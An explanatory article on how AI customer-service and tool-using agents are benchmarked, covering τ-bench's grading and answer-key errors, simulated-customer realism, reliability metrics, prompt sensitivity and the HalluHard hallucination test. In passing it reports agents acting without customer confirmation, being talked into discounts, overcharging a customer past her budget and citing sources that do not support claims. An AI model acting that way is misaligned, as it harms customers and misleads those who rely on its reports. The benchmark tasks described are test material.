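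The older models are much better at sounding like their time. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past. The chat version of Talkie scored 87.7 for fidelity to the intended date, compared with 13.8 for the modern Qwen2.5 72B. Qwen did better on knowledge questions, scoring 50.2 to Talkie's 22.6, probably in part because it is over five times larger.

Later facts can also get past a date limit on training text. Luo and colleagues point out that Talkie could name the US president in 1936. Scanned books often carry modern library stamps and catalogue notes, and the software that reads the scans can add errors. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), Talkie's developers avoided using modern AI tools to read the pages because these can insert present-day facts into old text.

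Training a model to chat can also bring in modern ideas, since people or modern models usually write or grade the examples. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues therefore accepted only answers whose words all came from a source passage published before 1914 or a short list of common function words.

For the film viewer, the ideal cutoff would be just before the film's release. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents chat models with strict cutoff dates, which keep later knowledge from influencing forecasts, and describes the resulting accuracy as a conservative lower bound. *DatedGPT* (2026) takes a similar approach with models of about one to two billion parameters. Models this small may be too weak to play a convincing viewer. A cutoff also can't make a model forget how to subtract or what happened in the scenes Hermione missed.

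A researcher who wants to use a strong modern model can ask it to choose among films released after its training data ended. Li and colleagues recommend the same approach for forecasting tests. However, each new model has more recent training data, so the researcher will have to keep finding newer films.

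## τ-bench: a test of customer-service agents and its errors

Developers also use simulated people to test agents that do real work. In the best-known test, *τ-bench* by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), one language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop, and the agent acts as the customer-service representative. Developers including OpenAI and Anthropic have reported new models' scores on it. An audit later found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and experiments with real people suggest that the simulated customers are too easy to deal with.

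### Booking a flight to Seattle

In each task, the agent receives a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database of customers and their bookings or orders. The simulated customer receives a private instruction describing what they want. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state it should be in, and the agent fails if they differ. In some tasks the agent must also give the customer certain information, and the program checks the agent's messages for it.

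*Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) quotes some of the airline's rules. Before changing a booking, the agent must list the details and get an explicit "yes". It must refuse requests that break the policy, and it may transfer a customer to a human only if it can't handle the request itself.

In one task, a customer, Mia Li, wants a one-way economy ticket from New York to Seattle on 20 May. Her private instruction adds that she won't leave before 11 a.m., accepts one stop, wants the cheapest option, has three bags and doesn't want insurance. She prefers to pay with two travel certificates, but if the airline accepts only one, she will use the larger and put the rest on a particular credit card. The instruction also tells her not to volunteer anything the agent hasn't asked for.

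A successful agent looks up Li's profile, asks about her preferences and searches for flights. When she tries to use both certificates, the agent has to refuse, because the policy allows only one per booking. She chooses the larger one, which covers $250, and puts the remaining $5 on the card. The agent lists the details and, after Li says yes, books the trip with a tool call. If it charges a different card, it fails, even if the rest of the conversation went well.

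This way of grading takes little compute and doesn't need a model judge, but it misses anything that doesn't change the database. An agent that booked the right flight without waiting for Li's "yes" would pass. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls such results "corrupt success" and separately checks what the agent did and what it said about the policy. In tasks where the right response is to change nothing, an agent that crashed after greeting the customer might also pass. Yao and colleagues themselves describe a pass as necessary but not sufficient for good service.

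### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Agents often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail at it on the next. There are two common ways to summarise repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in *k* tries, and pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the probability that all *k* succeed. If an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimates for that task are:

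$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. The denominator of each fraction is the number of ways to pick *k* of the *n* attempts. If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four attempts contain only successes, so pass^4 is about 21%. Every set of four contains at least one success, so pass@4 is 100%.

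Pass@k makes sense for programming, where a developer can run several attempts and keep one that works. An airline can't book a customer's flight eight times and keep the best result. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is:

$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

Its chance of succeeding at least once is almost exactly 1.

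This calculation assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent. An agent that always succeeded at nine tasks out of ten and always failed the tenth would also average 90%, but its pass^8 would be 90% rather than 43%. A company would much prefer this agent, because a person could handle the kind of request that the agent always fails.

In the original experiments, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try, but its pass^8 was below 25%. The gap persists in newer models. On CAR-bench, a related test of in-car assistants, the *Dev Set Leaderboard* shows GPT-5.2 succeeding on 68% of single tries and Claude Opus 4.6 on 67%. GPT-5.2 solves 53% of tasks in all three of three tries, and Claude solves 58%. If all tasks were equally hard, both of these figures would be only about 30%, so these agents tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks.

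### Wrong answers in the answer key

At Amazon, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked every task by hand for *SABER*. In one airline task, a customer complains about a delay but doesn't want to change or cancel the flight. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, but the answer key required the agent to issue a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Rewarding agents for giving money away is particularly unfortunate given how easily customers talked Claudius into discounts.

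The audit also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary details. For example, an instruction might tell the customer to pay with "the credit card" when two were on file and the answer key accepted only one.

Cuadron and colleagues estimated that these problems limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. The airline limit would be 52% if all 24 faulty tasks were impossible to pass, but some of the faults couldn't affect a grade. For instance, one correction only removes unnecessary flight searches and a calculation from the key, and these don't change the database.

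At least one of the corrections looks doubtful. A customer claims that someone already approved a cancellation by phone, and the revised answer key has the agent look up the reservation and then cancel it. Looking up the reservation doesn't confirm the phone call, so the corrected task seems to reward an agent for taking the customer's word.

Cuadron and colleagues then ran three models on the original and corrected tasks, with these average success rates over three runs:

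| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks after the corrections, so the errors had affected the ranking as well as the scores. But the auditors also made the customers' instructions more detailed, which may have made some tasks easier.

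In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead dropped the 24 faulty tasks and kept the other 26. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton University project that tests agents on public benchmarks, reports results for both versions. The best success rate is 58.8% on its page *τ-bench (airline, original)* and 83.1% on *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The average over the 13 agents on each page rises from about 44% to 62%. If the two pages list the same agents, the agents passed the faulty tasks only about a quarter of the time. Some of those tasks may also have been harder than the rest.

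Removing the faulty tasks also improved the agents' calibration, the match between their stated confidence and their results. An agent that solves a task correctly and says so looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. But the agents' consistency from run to run, which Rabanser and colleagues measured, did not reliably improve, so the faulty answer key doesn't explain their erratic behaviour.

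### Later versions and scores in late 2026

*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecom company whose customers have tools of their own. To fix a phone that has lost its connection, the agent may have to talk the customer through checking the settings. Agents did significantly worse when they had to guide a customer than when they controlled everything themselves.

According to Cuadron and colleagues, the new version, τ²-bench, kept the old airline and retail tasks, including their errors. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a program that blocks an agent's tool calls when they break a rule. Its developers had to delete the rule against cancelling a partly flown trip because τ²-bench's own solutions broke it.

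On 20 November 2026, GPT-5.1 led the τ²-bench airline tasks with 80.0%, according to OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*. OpenRouter passes users' requests to companies that host models, and it runs the test to compare those companies rather than the models. In August, AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* listed Claude Opus 4.6 first, with 91.9%. On a third version, τ³-bench, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro had the top score in June, with 72.9%, according to LLM Stats' *TAU3-Bench*, but only four models had scores.

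The retail score is almost exactly at the audit's estimated limit. If the faulty tasks are still in use, a better agent could hardly score higher. The airline score is 10 points above its estimated limit. Someone may have corrected the tasks, or the estimate may have been too low. A model could also have learned the expected answers, including wrong ones, if the tasks appeared in its training data. Tasks can also leak through an agent's file of worked examples, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard withdrew one agent's results for this reason in December 2025, as its *TAU-bench Airline* explains.

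### How realistic are the customers?

The simulated customer is also a language model pursuing a goal through a long conversation, so it can lose its role, as Salesforce's simulated buyers did when they began talking like sellers. *UserProxyBench* (2026), which grades simulated customers separately from agents, warns that they may leak information, make up facts about their situation or stop too early without changing the agent's score. One simulated telecom customer opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way." If Mia Li gave all her preferences in her first message, the agent could pass without knowing what to ask.

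τ²-bench reduces invention by tying what the telecom customer can do and see to the state of the simulated phone. But a customer can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a person, which *UserProxyBench* does not measure.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first tested how much the agent's success rate depends on which model plays the customer. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the customer model. The success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a difference larger than many that developers advertise as progress between models.

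They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They grouped tasks into six levels of difficulty by how many of five runs with a simulated customer the agent had completed successfully, from zero to five, and used three tasks from each level. This selection set the agent's average success rate with simulated customers at 50%. With American participants it was fairly close, at 45.2%.

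The individual levels matched much less well. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with a simulated customer, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with Americans. Part of the first difference is probably chance, because tasks picked for five failures in a row will tend to go better in any new set of runs, but that doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39%.

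The agent also served some people worse than others. It succeeded with 50.6% of requests from white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% from Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 people. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. A test with one simulated customer can't show differences between groups because it gives only a single average.

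Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. The human customers were solely responsible for 62.2% of their failures, often because they misunderstood the task or left out part of it. Simulated customers were solely responsible for 40.0% of theirs, so an agent can lose many points through no fault of its own, although agents in a real business do have to deal with confused customers.

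Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison, with 451 people and 31 simulated customers on all 165 tasks. For each habit they measured, such as politeness, they compared the simulated figure *M* with the human figure *H*:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

In the earlier study by Seshadri and colleagues, simulated customers used polite expressions in 39.2% of their turns and people in 19.9%, which would give a similarity of about 67. Zhou and colleagues combined such similarity scores with two others, which measured how closely the agent's success rates and the customers' ratings of the service matched the results with real people. The best simulated customer, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Four models specially trained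 to imitate users or behave more like people scored from 46.9 to 67.2.

The simulated customers tended to give all their information at once and seldom expressed real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they usually adjusted to it without complaint. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", and it made agents succeed more often than they did with people. The simulated customers also rated the service too highly. People's ratings had little relation to whether the agent passed, so a high score on τ-bench is poor evidence that customers would be happy.

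The participants in both studies were acting out someone else's request and had no trip or money of their own at stake, so real customers may be even less patient.

### What a score says about a deployed agent

A score of 80% means that a model in a particular harness, talking to a particular simulated customer, met the grader's conditions in 80% of its runs on a fixed set of tasks. This doesn't mean the agent would handle 80% of an airline's real requests correctly. Errors in the answer key usually lower scores and easy simulated customers raise them, so the real rate could be higher or lower.

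A comparison between two agents is more trustworthy if both were tested on the same version of the tasks with the same simulated customer. Even then, 50 tasks are a small sample. If an agent scores 80% on them, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so a 5-point lead may only reflect which tasks were in the test.

Individual failures can be more useful to a company than the score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.1 used the wrong payment method and charged $2,010 to a customer whose budget was $1,000. One such case justifies having the harness enforce a spending limit.

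A company that wants to estimate how its own agent will perform needs to test it with its own policy, a copy of its own database and human customers. It also needs to run each request several times and have someone read the successful conversations as well as the failed ones. The success rate it should require depends on whether a person checks the agent's work. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* describes 90% success with unpredictable failures as unacceptable for unattended customer service, though moderate reliability may be enough when a person reviews the results. At 90% success, an airline handling 1,000 requests a day would get about 100 of them wrong.

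## The same request in other words: the Princeton reliability study

Customers word the same request differently. In an illustration by Rabanser and colleagues, a travel company's agent correctly handles "Book me a flight to NYC departing Friday morning". But when another customer asks to fly to New York City, "leaving on Friday AM", the agent misunderstands "Friday AM" and books the wrong flight. The 2023 survey called the ability to handle such differences prompt robustness, and said agents would probably be worse at it than models that answer single questions.

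Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured prompt robustness in 15 models as part of a broader study of reliability. They found that agents cope better with failing tools than with reworded instructions. Later experiments suggest one reason is that rewording can stop a model from using a tool it needs. But some of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers grade answers, and some is ordinary variation between runs.

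### Four parts of reliability

The Princeton team's definition of reliability, drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, has four parts: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. A consistent agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. A robust agent keeps working when a tool fails, a database changes its format or a user rewords the request. A predictable agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong. Safety covers how often an agent breaks a rule, for example by changing a booking without checking who the customer is, and how much harm this does.

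The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026. Each attempted the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that remained after the audit, and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants. GAIA tasks have short factual answers, but finding them can require searching the web, reading files and running code.

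Every model ran each task five times in its original wording. GPT-4o then wrote five rewordings of each task, intended to keep exactly the same meaning. In other runs, the researchers made tools fail with a probability of 20%, or changed the names and formats the tools used. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence in the result. A model judge looked for safety violations.

### Getting the same result twice

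To measure outcome consistency, Rabanser and colleagues used this formula:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2$$

*T* is the number of tasks, and *p_t* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at task *t*. If an agent correctly approves a refund in three of five identical attempts, *p_t* is 0.6 and the task's score is (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. With four successes the score would be 0.36, and with five it would be 1.

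Two agents that each succeed 60% of the time can therefore get very different scores. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks scores 1, while an agent that succeeds in three of five runs on every task scores 0.04.

Consistency was low across the models, and the newest ones did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero wherever they could, but small numerical differences in how servers carry out the same calculation can still change an output. The agents tended to use a similar mix of actions in each run but in a different order.

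Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more. The formula may also contribute, because an agent that fails every time gets a perfect consistency score. An agent with only a 5% chance of success on each task would be expected to score at least 0.81. The formula also overstates consistency when there are only five runs. An agent whose success depended on a coin flip would average 0.2 rather than 0, because five flips can't split evenly and are sometimes more lopsided than three to two.

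### Reworded tasks and broken tools

Prompt robustness compares accuracy on the reworded tasks with accuracy on the originals:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy on reworded tasks}}{\text{accuracy on original tasks}},\ 1\right)$$

If an agent solves 80% of the original tasks and 68% of the reworded ones, its prompt robustness is 0.68/0.80, or 0.85. The score is capped at 1, so an agent gets no extra credit for doing better on the reworded tasks.

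The loss varied substantially between models, and the latest models generally did modestly better. Most models handled broken tools and changed data formats much better than reworded requests, and many of those scores were close to the maximum.

An agent can recover more easily from a failed tool call than from a misread request, because a failed call usually produces an error message and trying again often fixes it. If a tool fails at random 20% of the time, two attempts will both fail only 4% of the time. An agent that misreads a request gets no error message. It may search for flights on the wrong day while every tool works normally.

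The ratio can also hide changes in the results of individual tasks. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks in their original wording. When the tasks are reworded, it fails 12 that it had solved and solves 12 that it had failed. It still solves 80, so its robustness is 1, even though 24 results have changed. Averaging the five rewordings can also obscure one that causes many failures if the other four are harmless.

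Not all of those 24 changes need come from the wording, however. An inconsistent agent would change some of its results anyway. For a given consistency *C*, the expected share of tasks on which two runs disagree is:

$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{1 - C}{2}$$

An agent with a consistency of 0.6 would get different results on about 20 of 100 tasks if it ran twice with the same wording, so only about four changes would be left to attribute to the new wording. The Princeton team has the repeated runs to make this comparison task by task, but the robustness ratio doesn't use them.

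A smaller problem is that the cap biases the average downward. If wording had no effect on an agent, chance might still produce a ratio of 1.05 in half of all tests and 0.95 in the other half. The cap turns 1.05 into 1, so the average becomes 0.975 and the agent looks slightly sensitive to wording. This matters most on τ-bench, where there are only 26 tasks. Rewordings that accidentally changed a task would also lower the scores, so the results depend on GPT-4o having kept every detail.

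### Knowing when an answer is wrong

An unreliable agent would be easier to use if it could identify its own failures. Calibration measures whether its confidence is right on average. Rabanser and colleagues grouped results by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its success rate:

$$\text{calibration} = 1 - \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b\right|$$

Here *n_b* is the number of results in group *b*, *N* is the total, *ȳ_b* is the group's success rate and *c̄_b* is its average confidence.

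Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. The table compares two imaginary agents that each solve 70 of 100 tasks. Its last column shows the Princeton team's overall measure of predictability, which is one minus the Brier score.

| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibration | Discrimination | 1 − Brier score |
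|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70% | 70% | 1.00 | no better than chance | 0.79 |
| Agent B | 95% | 30% | 0.875 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its user cannot tell which 30 results are wrong. Agent B's percentages are less accurate, but a user who checked every result with confidence below 50% would catch all its mistakes.

Models have become noticeably better calibrated, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. This may be because better models no longer make the obvious mistakes, and the remaining ones are harder for them to detect. A company can't assume that an agent whose average confidence matches its accuracy will send the right cases to a person.

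### Small gains over two years

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of model releases, but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, although they don't rule out other differences between the benchmarks as the cause.

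The slow progress is partly due to how the overall score is calculated. The score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. Robustness is itself an average of three measures, and two of these, for tool failures and changed formats, were already near their maximum. The third, prompt robustness, makes up only a ninth of the overall score, so raising it from 0.8 to 1 would add about 0.02.

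Safety did improve, with the newest models breaking far fewer rules on τ-bench. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and the most common were still wrong charges and refunds.

The slow improvement in consistency is harder to dismiss, because the researchers measured it directly and found it on both benchmarks. But they used only one harness for each benchmark, and a different harness might produce a different pattern. For example, a harness can affect whether a model uses its tools when the wording changes.

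### A question about a molecule

In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) traced one way wording affects an agent. They gave six open models questions about molecules, graphs, music, tables and mathematics, each with five wordings of the instruction. The models could call programs that supplied answers or useful intermediate results.

One question gave a molecule's chemical formula in a standard text notation and asked how many heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen) it had. With four of the five wordings, Qwen3-8B called a tool that counted the atoms and then chose the right answer. With the fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, the model tried to count the atoms by writing out the count, reached its length limit without calling the tool, and got the answer wrong. When the researchers put the tool's report directly in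 the prompt, the model answered correctly with all five wordings.

They then measured how much wording affects comparisons between models. For two models *a* and *b*, the spread is the range of the difference in their accuracy across wordings:

$$S_{ab} = \max_w D_{ab}(w) - \min_w D_{ab}(w)$$

*D_ab(w)* is model *a*'s accuracy minus model *b*'s with wording *w*. If *a* leads by 10 percentage points with one wording and trails by 7 with another, the spread is 0.17. The median spread on the molecule questions was 0.17 when models had to call the tools themselves and 0.02 when the prompt already contained the report.

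The difference came mostly from how often models called the tool. A model's accuracy with a given wording can be written as:

$$\text{accuracy} = a_0 + c(a_1 - a_0)$$

Here *c* is the share of questions on which the model calls a tool, *a_1* is its accuracy on those questions and *a_0* is its accuracy on the rest. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time when it calls a tool and 50% of the time when it doesn't. If it calls a tool on 95% of questions, it scores about 97%. If another wording lowers that share to 55%, it scores about 77%, although its knowledge of chemistry hasn't changed.

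Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this explanation by replacing some of the tools' reports with wrong answers. The models called the tools about as often as before, but the extra spread shrank as more reports were wrong, and eventually disappeared. This is expected if the spread came from calling, because a call helps little when half the reports are wrong. Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 did not call tools more consistently when allowed four times as much text, so the length limit wasn't the main problem.

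Some differences in wording were substantive. Some instructions included a clause asking for only the answer, and with those Qwen2.5-72B called a tool on at most 3% of questions, compared with at least 61% with the others. The clause could reasonably mean that the model should do nothing except answer. Once the researchers removed it, the model called a tool with every wording. But removing it made little difference to Qwen3-8B or Phi-4, so the clause can't explain all the variation.

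The effect of wording also depended on how models called tools. In the main experiment, they wrote their calls as plain text. When three models instead used their built-in structured format, they called a tool on every molecule question, and the researchers detected no extra spread. Many commercial agents use such a format, so they may be less sensitive to wording than these results suggest. But even with this format, Mistral-Small-24B called a tool on between 28% and 90% of questions about tables, depending on the wording. On those questions, the tools supplied values that the model still had to combine.

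For an agent with one essential lookup, the simplest fix is to have the harness run it and put the result in the prompt. A booking agent that always needs the customer's reservation then doesn't have to decide whether to look it up. This fix is harder to apply to open-ended tasks, because developers can't predict what information the agent will need.

### Prompts that affect one another

Most agents make many decisions of this kind, and the result of each becomes part of the prompt for the next, so a wording that leads an agent to skip one lookup can affect everything it does afterwards. Small effects at each step also compound. If a task takes ten independent steps and a new wording lowers an agent's chance of getting each one right from 98% to 95%, the agent's chance of completing the task falls from 82% to 60%.

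The prompts can also interact. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that, for a particular wording, moving the tool description into the system prompt changed how often a model called the tools by up to a half. A wording that works with one tool description may fail with another, so a developer can't safely test each prompt separately. Five wordings of a request and three tool descriptions, each in two possible places, make 30 combinations.

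*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect over longer tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of a household. The researchers rewrote each of 226 instructions in 29 ways, producing 6,554 new ones. For example, "put a book in sidetable" might become an instruction to put a novel in the end table. The agents' success rates fell by between 21% and 52% of their original values.

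The models could usually interpret the new words. Given a full list of objects, models with 7 billion parameters matched an unfamiliar name to the right object nearly 80% of the time. Yet while carrying out tasks, the agents that Kim and colleagues tested after further training picked up a visible target more than 90% of the time when the instruction used its original name, but only 20% to 56% of the time when it used a synonym.

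This comes close to showing that a wording problem grows when a model has to act, but the model could see every possible object in the matching test and not in the household. There, an agent looking for a "novel" might see a "book" and keep searching in case another room had a novel. These agents had also trained on a small set of fixed instructions, which probably made them unusually dependent on the original words.

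Some of the new instructions were also poor substitutes for the originals. One replaced the order to put a book on the table with the question "is the book in the sidetable yet?", which a helpful agent might answer without moving the book. But changing an object's name hurt performance far more than most changes to the action did, and that finding doesn't depend on such questions.

Kim and colleagues reduced the problem without retraining the models. Their program compares the object names in the instruction with the objects seen so far, estimates whether a better match is likely to turn up, then substitutes the name used in the household. This raised one agent's success rate from 61.8% to 77.4%, still well below its 95.8% on the original instructions.

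A longer task doesn't always make things worse, since reading a reliable tool's report can make an agent's later answers more stable.

### A new wording or just another run?

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave agents folders of invented public-service records, such as a hospital's staffing plans, and very vague prompts such as "Do what you want." In their main experiment with ten models, agents given open-ended prompts produced a file or a task they had set themselves in 18.7% of runs. When the prompt asked for a summary of the files, they did so in 86.0%.

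A smaller test ran two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, ten times on each combination of four rewordings and four settings, for 320 runs in all. The general character of each model's work stayed the same. Llama's files contained only filler, and what Qwen wrote agreed with the records. But how often each model responded in a given way changed a great deal. Llama produced something in 30% to 100% of runs, depending on the wording and setting. In the education setting, the share of runs in which Qwen wrote that it needed an instruction was 60% with the original prompt, 0% with one rewording and 100% with another.

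Some of this may have been variation between runs. In the local-government setting, Llama produced something in 53% of runs with the original prompt, compared with 80% and 100% for two rewordings. But when Kozachek and Srivastava repeated the original prompt with the same random seeds, the rate was 100%, so repeating the test changed the result as much as rewording the prompt did.

A more convincing comparison comes from Llama, which produced something in 17 of 40 runs when the prompt was "No task has been assigned to you." and in 32 of 40 when it was "There is currently no task for you to complete." The second wording gave the higher rate in all four settings, which would be unlikely if the wording had no effect. But these are small models with almost no direction, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a stronger agent with a clear job.

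### Easy questions for the newest models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by Google researchers, tested more recent models on 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in groups of four, with an original and three close variants in each.

The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, their average fell to 85.8%. The top score was 92.4%, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). All five models solved every group at least once in four tries, so their remaining problem was consistency.

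This is good evidence that the newest models are still inconsistent, but weaker evidence about prompt robustness. According to Faisal, the variants can change the objects or layout as well as the wording. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and a model that miscounts mugs may do so however the question is phrased.

The exam probably also makes failures look more common than they are on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries. They also left out tools and harnesses to test the model alone, so an agent built on the same model could do better or worse.

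### Evidence for smaller effects

Wording mattered much less in HumanStudy-Bench, the test of simulated participants in classic experiments. Liu and colleagues wrote two new versions of a prompt that gave each participant's demographic details, then tried all three versions with two models on two experiments. Scores for agreement with human results varied by 1.9 to 8.8 percentage points. Changing what the prompt told the model about the participant, for example by adding a life story, moved scores by more than 32 points.

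Rewriting the experiments' own materials had a similarly small effect. Across four models, the average score fell from 0.968 to 0.924 in one experiment and from 0.352 to 0.321 in another.

These results don't contradict the molecule experiment, because the simulated participants had no tools to call. The scores also describe whole groups of 256 and 468 participants in the two experiments used for the prompt test. Many participants could change their answers in opposite directions and leave the group's result almost the same, just as changes can cancel out in the Princeton ratio. This may not matter to a social scientist who needs only the group result, but it matters to a customer whose own booking goes wrong.

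Grading may also make models look more sensitive to wording than they are. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski cite a 2025 paper by Hua and colleagues, *Flaw or artifact?*, which attributes much of the reported sensitivity to crude methods of extracting answers. For example, a grading program that looks for the letter B at the start of a reply may mark a right answer wrong if a new wording leads the model to write "The correct option is B". Hua and colleagues found that rankings of models were much more consistent across wordings when a language model graded the answers.

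The Warsaw experiments partly support this. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski first took each model's answer from the start of its response, then from a line set aside for the answer. This change reduced the median spread between models from 0.25 to 0.05 on questions about graphs, but made almost no difference on the molecule and music questions.

The objection applies more to the Princeton results on GAIA than to those on τ-bench. GAIA compares an agent's final answer with the expected text and allows only some differences in format, so a new wording could lower an agent's score by changing how it writes a correct answer. τ-bench checks the database, so a booking for the wrong day counts as an error however the agent describes it.

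## HalluHard: invented facts and the failure to say "I don't know"

A database check can catch a booking for the wrong day, but much of what agents write, such as the Venmo account Claudius hallucinated, can't be checked against a database.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models hallucinate in long answers that have to cite sources. Even the best model tested, with web search on, failed to support about 30% of its claims. The best-known theory attributes hallucination to both the way models learn facts and tests that reward guessing. It explains errors about obscure facts well, but it explains less well why models misreport sources they have found.

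### Does the source support the claim?

HalluHard has 950 starting questions, with 250 each on law, research and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. In one legal question, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse, and a witness wants to testify that the night before the assault, the mechanic talked about visiting his mother 1,000 miles away. The model has to explain whether a court would admit the testimony. Half the research questions come from famous papers with more than 1,000 citations, and half from obscure ones with 5 to 30.

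After the model answers, another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, then a second. Each question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

For every subject except programming, an automatic judge splits the answers into individual claims and looks up the cited sources on the web, opening the full text where it can. It checks whether each source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. One model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge", and cited the SimpleQA paper. The paper exists, but it requires answers that don't change over time, so someone who checked only that the paper was real would miss the mistake.

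In programming, the judge checks each answer for packages, functions and options that don't exist, and a single one makes the whole answer fail. The average across subjects therefore mixes percentages of claims with percentages of answers.

HalluHard counts unsupported claims as hallucinations, so a correct statement with the wrong citation fails. A model without web access also has to cite references from memory, which few experts could do reliably. This helps explain why GPT-5 with reasoning had a hallucination rate of 64.8% on HalluHard, while OpenAI reported 3.7% without browsing on FActScore, a test of short biographies. A model's measured hallucination rate depends heavily on the questions.

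To check the judge, two postgraduates spent about ten hours on more than 120 claims from ten answers about research. They agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, and the judge agreed with their shared verdict 87.9% of the time. The judge did better than two other automatic judges, but it disagreed with people often enough that small gaps between models mean little.

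### What web search changes

Fan and colleagues tested two models both with and without search. The table gives their hallucination rates, with GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode:

| Subject | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
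| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

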